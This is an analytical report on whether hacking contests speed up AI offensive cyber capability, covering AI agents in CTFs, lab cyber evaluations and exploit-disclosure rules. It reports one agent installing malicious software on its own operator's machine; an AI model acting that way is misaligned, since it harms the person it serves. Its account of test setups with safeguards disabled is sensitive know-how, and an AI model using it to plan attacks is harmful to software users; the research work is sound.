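By 2026, most of the strongest human teams had adopted agents themselves. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that at Hack The Box's annual contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but only 16 of the next 75 did. That doesn't prove that agents improved those teams' rankings, since good teams usually try new tools first. Accounts that teams had registered for agents earned 4.6 percent of the points. AI's real share was probably larger, because that figure excludes answers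 that players got from a chatbot and submitted from ordinary accounts.

The median solve at Hack The Box's contest came 26 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Pogorelec points out that the problems, the entrants and their preparation had all changed, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to AI. The company's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 allowed a better comparison, because teams with and without AI faced the same problems. Teams with AI solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but among the top 5 percent the ratio was only 1.69. The only team to solve all 36 problems was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

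Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In July, an AI entrant reached the finals of South Korea's Codegate contest and came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). At DEF CON in August, the car-security firm AUTOCRYPT won a side contest in car hacking, up from third a year earlier, solving every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours allowed. The firm used several AI agents to look for flaws, according to *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (ThreatCluster, 2026), but AUTOCRYPT built the AI platform and has an obvious reason to advertise it.

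### How much the scaffold matters

The makers of CAI spent about 500 hours on the system they entered in AI vs. Humans, while another entrant spent 17 hours adjusting the instructions for existing agents. If contests had sped up AI hacking mainly by producing better scaffolds, it should be hard to do well without an elaborate one.

By late 2025, ordinary AI products could compete with strong human teams in live hacking contests. For *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered three contests using OpenAI's standard products. They pasted each problem into ChatGPT with a short request to solve it, or used Codex, the company's coding agent. When an answer failed, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF, one of the hardest contests of the year, finishing between teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It came 49th of 474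 and 43rd of 518 at the other two. GPT-5 solved one code-breaking problem in 35 minutes. Among the human teams that solved it, the fastest took 25 minutes and the median took almost six hours.

The researchers picked the contests and passed messages back and forth, but they did not build an agent for this, so anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could have done the same.

Tang and colleagues compared four scaffold designs and found that the choice made a large difference with strong models, but all four did about equally badly with weaker ones. With strong models, agents that could plan over a long period and interact freely with their tools did best, while those with a fixed set of tools soon stopped making progress. A contest that teaches people to build better scaffolds can therefore help them get more from the models they have, up to a limit set by the companies that train the models.

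### Contests for people who build agents

Tencent's 2025 contest illustrates how an event might speed up AI attack capability. Entrants had to build agents that could carry out an attack with no human help. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* reports 238 teams and 518 people, including entrants from Carnegie Mellon, Imperial College London, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Huawei. The contest ran for seven days and 14 stages, and gave entrants a common set of tasks, a deadline and a ranking that showed whose approach worked best.

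Governments and universities have started similar events. South Korea's 2026 AI hacking-defence contest attracted 260 teams, and one task in the final required players to design and build their own agents (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). The finalists worked with four AI models developed in South Korea. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that good models were not enough without security experts who could use them well. The contest was meant to train defenders, but much of what they learned about running agents would also help attackers.

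Contests can also bring out abilities that a developer's own tests miss, a problem Palisade's researchers call the "evals gap". In early results on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test, for instance, language models seemed poor at attacks on memory, until Google's Project Naptime changed the set-up and scored 100 percent. A contest invites many people to look for such changes at once. In one sense it only reveals what the model could already do. But an ability does no harm while nobody knows how to use it, so a contest that teaches hundreds of people to use it does speed up attack capability in practice.

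None of this measures the size of the effect. Two people meeting at Tencent's contest might exchange an idea that saves them a month of work, or they might have already read the same idea on GitHub. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who made CAI, don't credit contests with their decision to develop it. They write that they kept investing because CAI had found serious flaws in a real heat pump and the manufacturer had left them unfixed for more than 120 days. They entered the Dragos contest to test the agent.

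Contest material probably helps developers with weaker models more than it helps the leaders, who have less to catch up on. Zhuo and colleagues trained a free model on contest runs and brought it close to a commercial model from the year before, a real gain for anyone who cannot obtain the best models.

### The Chinese company 360

Qihoo 360, whose employee won the first Tianfu Cup, won the revived contest in 2026 and gave AI much of the credit. The company said a system of cooperating agents had contributed to about half of the vulnerabilities it found for the contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The company also said the system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, more than 50 of them severe. One was a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had supposedly gone unnoticed for eight years until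 an agent found it within minutes.

Outsiders can check very little of this. "Contributed to" could mean that an agent found the flaw and wrote the exploit, or that it sorted crash reports for a person who did both. The best-documented example casts doubt on the rest, because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 claimed for its system. The researchers may have reported it first, or 360 may have claimed something it didn't find.

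Benincasa, who analysed 360's announcements, thinks the company's AI is significant but doesn't match the reasoning ability of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. He compares it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but doesn't do the whole job alone. He told Bloomberg that even if 360 had overstated some claims, the underlying capability was maturing, according to Insurance Journal's version of the Bloomberg story. 360 did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

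In June 2026, 360 presented two new tools, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for defence. It said the first had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. Quartz reports that Reuters could not verify the figures. The authorities may not have examined the others yet, and confirmed flaws could still be minor.

360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up the difference with its own security knowledge, vulnerability data and automated tools, and compared this to organising a professional team instead of raising "a genius hacker". If he is right, human expertise can partly make up for a weaker model, and 360's staff gained some of their expertise at contests.

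But the Tianfu Cup is unlikely to be the reason 360 built its system. The company sells security products and would want to find flaws faster even without a contest. It must also have had the system working before the contest began. When Zhou argued in June that China needed such a weapon, he pointed to Mythos, an American model, and said that no side should be the only one to have it. The contest gave 360 a victory to advertise and may have given it a deadline to work toward.

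### General-purpose models without contest training

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how much better Anthropic's models became at attack from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The researchers asked both models to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. In another test, on open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 had never got further than a moderately serious crash.

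The researchers used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They directed each copy of the model to a different file, starting with the files the model had judged most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

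Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, companies competing to sell better programming assistants will also produce models that are better at hacking, with or without contests.

OpenAI's models improved just as abruptly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the British institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to last much longer than one round of tests. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

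| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is hard to think of a development at hacking contests in those four months that could explain the difference. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. A model that can build the tools it needs depends less on a scaffold refined for a contest.

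Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no security staff watched the network or responded to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, much as if somebody had already broken in. Irregular, a company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not break into fully hardened targets and was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. These limits matter a good deal for judging how dangerous the models are, but less for the comparison with contests, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

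The general-purpose models have probably read thousands of contest write-ups, which is a bigger problem for the argument that contests didn't contribute to their skills. Anthropic says it didn't "explicitly" train Mythos to attack, but the model could still have learned from write-ups. OpenAI describes security training for Astra, but that training was meant to make it refuse forbidden requests for hacking help. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick the models into giving such help, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These results don't show where Astra learned its hacking skills.

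One of GPT-5's contest solutions shows why the source is so hard to establish. A service encrypted messages in three layers, each with its own five-character key. With 36 possible characters, there are about 60 million possibilities for one key, but far too many for all three together:

36¹⁵ ≈ 2⁷⁸

GPT-5 chose a message that made the first layer cancel out. It worked forwards through the second layer and backwards through the third, looking for a pair of keys that gave the same result in the middle. It then only had to guess the first key. The attack took about 2²⁸ steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. Textbooks teach both cancelling a layer and meeting in the middle, and players have explained them in many write-ups. GPT-5 could have learned them from either, and quite possibly would have succeeded with the textbooks alone.

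The evidence suggests that contests mostly reveal what the leading models can do. The largest jumps came with new models, simple scaffolds were enough to use those models, and companies had strong commercial reasons to train them even without contests. Contests probably do speed up progress modestly for weaker models and for the people who build agents.

### Bans and separate scoreboards

As agents improve, attackers will have less reason to study how human contestants solved a problem, because they can ask a model for an exploit instead. Contests may remain useful for training the people who direct the agents. At the US college defence contest in April 2026, one attacker came back from lunch to find that an agent had spotted newly installed software, looked up its default password and broken in. Another attacker's agent began installing malicious software on the attacker's own computer.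 The two attackers told The New York Times that the agents were only as good as the people using them, though both used older models than those that beat Zero Energy.

Some organisers allow AI and others restrict it. Hack The Box asks teams to register agents under their own accounts, and at NeuroGrid it compared teams with and without AI separately. LakeCTF, hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI completely in 2026. Its organisers told EPFL that most large contests had banned AI only in part and that theirs was the first major open CTF to ban it entirely. One American player welcomed the ban, saying CTFs had become mostly about "who has better AI".

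A complete ban is practical at LakeCTF's final, where organisers can watch 80 people in a room for eight hours. It would be much harder to enforce online, where nobody can see a player's second screen. The organisers also tried problems that a chatbot could not easily take over, such as getting a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string.

Such a ban doesn't keep contest material from AI developers, since the problems and write-ups can still go online afterwards. It may increase the supply by keeping problem authors interested. Deirdre Rochat, who helped found LakeCTF, said that authors find it far more motivating to design problems for a person than for a machine. If they lost interest, developers would have fewer new problems to test and train on. But contests open to agents can also provide records of real runs. Palisade, for example, published the full transcripts of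 GPT-5's attempts.

### Comparisons that could settle the question

A model maker could train two copies of the same model, replace the contest material in one copy's training data with other security writing, and test both on unfamiliar real software. It could then express the difference between their results in months. If the copy without contest material did about as well as the company's best model from two months earlier, contests would have advanced the model's attack capability by about two months. Only a few companies could afford to do this with a leading model, and a result from a small model might not apply to a large one.

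Testing whether contests improve scaffolds would be much cheaper. Before a contest like Tencent's, the organisers could collect every team's agent, then collect the newer versions a few months later and run both on the same model and the same unseen problems. They would also need agents from developers who did not enter, for comparison, because scaffolds improve without contests too. CAI would be convenient to test first because its code is public and it entered at least three contests in 2025. If its later versions do no better than the earlier ones on the same model, then what its makers learned at contests contributed little to its rise from 859th place to sixth.

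## Whether disclosure rules and travel limits slow the spread

Pwn2Own's organisers keep the details of an exploit from the public until the product's maker has had time to fix the flaw. Since 2018 China has stopped its best hackers from competing abroad and entitled officials to what they find. Both approaches stop foreign spectators from learning an attack, but they differ in who knows the details before the flaw is fixed. At Pwn2Own these are the organisers and the product's maker, while in China they can include government officials.

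### From the stage to the patch

A Pwn2Own contestant gets three attempts of ten minutes each. Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks* reports that after a successful attack, the contestant explains the method to the product's maker in a private room and hands over a full write-up. If the flaw is new, the maker then has 90 days to patch it. The Zero Day Initiative normally allows 120 days for flaws reported outside the contest, and sometimes less if an earlier fix was incomplete.

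Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, the organiser's paying customers may receive filters against an attack at the same time as the maker is told of the flaw, before there is a patch. According to Trend Micro's *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)*, customers had this protection an average of more than 90 days before the patch in 2024. But a skilled person who took a filter apart might learn roughly where the flaw is.

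A software maker can fix a flaw well before the deadline. On 21 May 2026, five days after the Berlin contest closed, the organiser told Microsoft about a flaw in SharePoint, its server software for sharing documents. The organiser announced the fix 55 days later, on 15 July, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

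This process is good at keeping exploits from rival contestants and the audience, but it does much less to restrict people who already know them. Although the organiser owns a winning exploit after the contest, the winner still knows how it works, and the winner's colleagues may too. The researcher who won the SharePoint prize in 2025 worked for the cybersecurity arm of Viettel, a telecommunications company that Vietnam's military operates, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). There is no sign that Viettel misused the flaw.

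The duty to hand over an exploit also applies only to winners. Under the Zero Day Initiative rules for May 2026, an entrant who withdraws after the contest has started loses points but isn't explicitly required to hand over the exploit. An entrant may never get to compete if a rival breaks the same target first. According to BestHub, a weak source, the contest received more submissions in 2026 than it could process, and a researcher called ggwhyp reported directly to Mozilla instead. Others could have kept their exploits or sold them.

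### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Pwn2Own's disclosure process appears to have failed in 2025, though nobody has shown where. At the contest, Viettel researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa broke into SharePoint by combining a login bypass with a flaw in how the server unpacks data. Attackers were trying to exploit the same two flaws before Microsoft released a patch.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Khoa demonstrates the attack, and Microsoft receives the exploit and write-up |
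| 24 June | Microsoft's security partners start to receive advance details, by Childs's account of the usual schedule |
| 7 July | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches |
| 18 July | A group based in China begins using the flaws to install ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft publishes a warning about the attacks |
| 20 August | Microsoft announces limits on what Chinese partners receive |

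Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July and names two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, among the attackers. The security firm Check Point also saw attempts that day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. China denies carrying out such attacks.

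If the date is right, the first attackers can't have learned about the flaws from the patch or from the technical details researchers published later. They must have found both flaws themselves or received them from somebody. Finding the same pair independently is less likely than finding one of them, although anyone looking for a complete way into SharePoint would need both kinds of flaw. Microsoft says Linen Typhoon has historically relied on existing exploits, which makes it more plausible that somebody supplied this exploit.

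Childs, of the Zero Day Initiative, suspects a leak from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws so they can protect their customers. He said in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that the first details go out two weeks before a patch. The attacks began 13 days into that period, which fits his theory, but the contestant's employer, the organiser and Microsoft had all had the details for longer. Childs works for the organiser, so it would suit him if the leak had happened elsewhere.

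FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports that Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme to limit Chinese companies' access. According to Slashdot, partners in countries that require firms to report flaws to their governments now get a general written description when the patch comes out, instead of working demonstration code. Natto Thoughts, a newsletter on Chinese hacking, had described how Chinese partners promised Microsoft to keep flaws secret while Chinese policies encouraged or required them to report what they knew. The change removes the two weeks in which a Chinese partner could have passed on an exploit, but it also delays protection for the partner's customers.

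Most of the known damage came after the patch. Claims Journal reports that hackers attacked about 100 organisations over a single weekend in July, some ten days after Microsoft had released a fix that they had found a way around. Complete secrecy until 8 July might not have saved those organisations, although early access to the details would have given the attackers more time to get around the patch. A better patch would have protected more people than sharing the details with fewer partners.

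### When the details become public

The disclosure of a SharePoint flaw that Nguyễn Tiến Giang of STAR Labs showed at Pwn2Own in Vancouver in 2023 followed the intended process more closely, but attackers still used the flaw. Microsoft patched it in June, and Nguyễn published a detailed explanation in September. The Hacker News reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in January 2024 that attackers were exploiting it, when Microsoft's customers had had seven months to update. The attackers may have learned how to exploit it from Nguyễn's explanation, the patch or other people's published code.

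Pwn2Own's disclosure deadline delays the spread of an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The delay mainly helps people who update promptly. Publication also reveals the technique, so defenders can study it and attackers can try it on other products. A contest that never published its findings would keep some techniques from attackers, but makers would feel less pressure to fix their products.

### How Chinese teams left Pwn2Own

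In 2017, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 argued that Chinese hackers' discoveries should stay in China. He sat on a political advisory body to the government at the time, and his company had competed at Pwn2Own that year.

No Chinese team came to Pwn2Own in 2018. Researchers usually attribute this to a government travel ban. Childs told Insurance Journal that Chinese companies had won the contest's top title every time since it was introduced in 2016. Teams that successful are unlikely to have all lost interest at once.

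The travel limit seems to have applied mainly to contests where players reveal flaws in real products. The Chinese team Tea Deliverers, for example, came third at the 2019 DEF CON CTF finals in Las Vegas. The organisers of that contest write the vulnerable software themselves, so foreign rivals could learn about the team's techniques but not about unpatched flaws in iPhones or Windows.

China's 2018 contest rules require flaws found in China to be reported to both the product's maker and the police. On paper, the maker learns of a flaw much as it does after Pwn2Own, but the police may also learn of it while attacks using it still work.

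### What the 2021 rules require

In 2021 China extended its reporting rules beyond contests. The Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities require companies that supply network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days, but only encourage independent researchers to report to the government. A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's phone may therefore have no legal duty to tell the ministry, though an employer or contest organiser can still insist on it. Insurance Journal describes a broader rule than the text contains, under which every flaw that Chinese researchers find must go to the ministry within 48 hours.

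China's foreign ministry said the rules "explicitly support" telling a product's maker about flaws directly, even if the maker is foreign, according to Insurance Journal. The rules forbid people to give unpublished details of flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but can't give the same details to Pwn2Own's organiser, Trend Micro, because it doesn't make Windows.

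Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to American companies. Benincasa examined reports from 2017 to 2023, a period that includes the travel limits and more than two years of the new rules, and Chinese researchers submitted 27 percent of them. This is strong evidence that China did not cut foreign makers off completely. It doesn't show how many flaws researchers withheld, or how many flaws officials saw before the companies did.

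Evidence about the officials comes mostly from the leaked i-Soon chats, in which employees discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the chats for the Atlantic Council, told Insurance Journal that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request suggests that people in the business expected the police to have the flaws, but evidence that the ministry had handed them over would be stronger.

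Western agencies also keep flaws secret. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on Chinese cyber policy, pointed out that the National Security Agency hoards vulnerabilities, some of which became public when a group called the Shadow Brokers released the agency's tools in 2016. Childs replied, in effect, that the agency does not force researchers to hand anything over. An agency that has to find or buy exploits gets them more slowly and expensively than one that can demand them.

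### The Tianfu Cup after 2021

The Tianfu Cup was largest in 2021, when contestants earned $1.9 million for attacks on products such as Windows, iOS and Chrome, according to Briefly. War on the Rocks reports that DeSombre counted 30 successful exploits against important American software, 40 percent more than Pwn2Own had that year. Foreign software makers had a lot to lose if the exploits were reported only to Chinese officials.

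The contest did not take place in 2022, and in 2023 it turned to Chinese products as targets. The change may have served domestic surveillance, but Benincasa links it to "Delete America", the government's drive to replace foreign technology with Chinese equipment. That motive is defensive, because a country that runs its offices on domestic software needs to know that software's flaws. The choice of targets alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

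After another two-year gap, the police ministry announced on 16 January 2026 that the contest would return, and it ran on 29 and 30 January. The target list again included foreign products, among them the iPhone 17 and Windows 11, according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. The contest's website blocked visitors from outside China and went offline after the event. The organisers published no results, but Qihoo 360 announced that it had won with help from its AI system.

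SecurityWeek reported that the Tianfu Cup's rewards were much smaller than in its best years. VPNCentral puts the whole prize fund at one million yuan, about $140,000. Pwn2Own offered $250,000 in May 2026 for a single attack on Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, so someone with an exploit that valuable would have had little financial reason to take it to the Tianfu Cup.

The small prizes could mean that contestants brought weaker exploits, or that the police have other ways to get companies to take part, such as contracts, prestige or pressure. A general decline in Chinese bug-hunting probably doesn't explain them, because Natto Thoughts found in October 2025 that the field had more players and bigger prizes than before. Without results, outsiders can't tell whether anybody broke into the iPhone.

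Apple's and Microsoft's security notes could provide a partial check on whether the organisers told them about flaws from the January contest. If they did, some fixes in the following months should credit the contestants, as Apple credited the iPhone hacker who won at the first Tianfu Cup. Missing credits would be harder to interpret, since contestants may have stayed anonymous or found nothing.

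### GeekCon abroad, and HP's withdrawal from Tokyo

Not every Chinese exploit contest became more closed. GeekPwn, now called GEEKCON, moved to Singapore and in 2025 held contests in Dubai and Shanghai, where entrants exploited previously unknown flaws in smart glasses and a smart motorcycle. One laboratory that won an award had members who had also competed in the Tianfu Cup. Players can therefore carry techniques between open and closed contests, and an event in Dubai gives foreigners a chance to see those techniques. However, Chinese contestants are still bound by Chinese law when a contest moves abroad.

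Western export controls on "intrusion software" also led HP, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, to withdraw from the Japanese edition of Pwn2Own in 2015. The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export rules for weapons and sensitive technology. Its members added intrusion software in 2013, partly to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But a researcher who takes an exploit to Tokyo, or explains it to an American company there, may also be exporting controlled technology.

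The members amended the controls in December 2017 to exempt information that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. Pwn2Own had already returned to Tokyo in 2016 under its new owner, Trend Micro, so the old controls had made the contest legally risky but not impossible. Export controls still affect the contest, whose 2026 rules make contestants responsible for complying with them and exclude residents of countries under American sanctions.

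HP's withdrawal is good evidence that a broad export rule can discourage people from disclosing flaws to product makers. There is no comparable evidence that the rule kept exploits from spies or criminals. People who sell exploits secretly can ignore a licensing rule more easily than a large company with a public contest can.

### What a closed contest changes

Each restriction affects different kinds of transfer, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

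| Restriction | What it slows | What it leaves open or makes worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own's private handover and 90-day deadline | Exploits reaching rivals and spectators before a patch | Early leaks, attacks on machines without the patch, and the spread of techniques after publication | Good, because makers and security firms publish dates |
| Microsoft's limits on Chinese partners | Exploits passing through security companies to the Chinese state | Leaks from other partners, the contestant or Microsoft | Weak, because nobody has traced the 2025 leak |
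| China's limits on foreign contests | Exploits and techniques reaching foreign teams and organisers | Exploits reaching Chinese officials | Good for the teams' absence, weaker for what officials received |
| China's 2021 rules | Unpublished flaws reaching foreigners other than the maker | Product makers' reports reaching the state before a patch | The text is clear, but what officials do with the reports is not |
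| Export controls on intrusion software | Exploits crossing borders legally, including to makers before the 2017 amendment | Secret sales, and transfer within a country | Good for the effect on HP, none for the effect on attackers |

A government that closes a contest to foreigners slows the spread of techniques to other countries, because foreign teams can't study the attacks and foreign companies can't meet players they might hire. But officials who receive the exploits gain more than the foreigners would have, because foreign spectators at Pwn2Own learn very little before vendors patch the flaws.

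How much officials gain from an exploit depends on whether the software's maker is also told. If somebody tells the police and Microsoft on the same day, and Microsoft takes 55 days to release a fix, as it did in 2026, the police have an exploit that works everywhere for about eight weeks. If nobody tells Microsoft, the exploit may work for much longer, since even the lower of the two disputed averages for the life of a secret zero-day is about one year. In eight weeks the police could use the exploit against a few chosen people, but a year would give them time to plan the kind of slow, precise operation that Smeets describes.

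The travel limit therefore harms users less than failing to tell makers about flaws in their products would. China could keep its contestants at home and still show that it tells makers promptly, by publishing the date of each report once a patch is out, as the Zero Day Initiative does.
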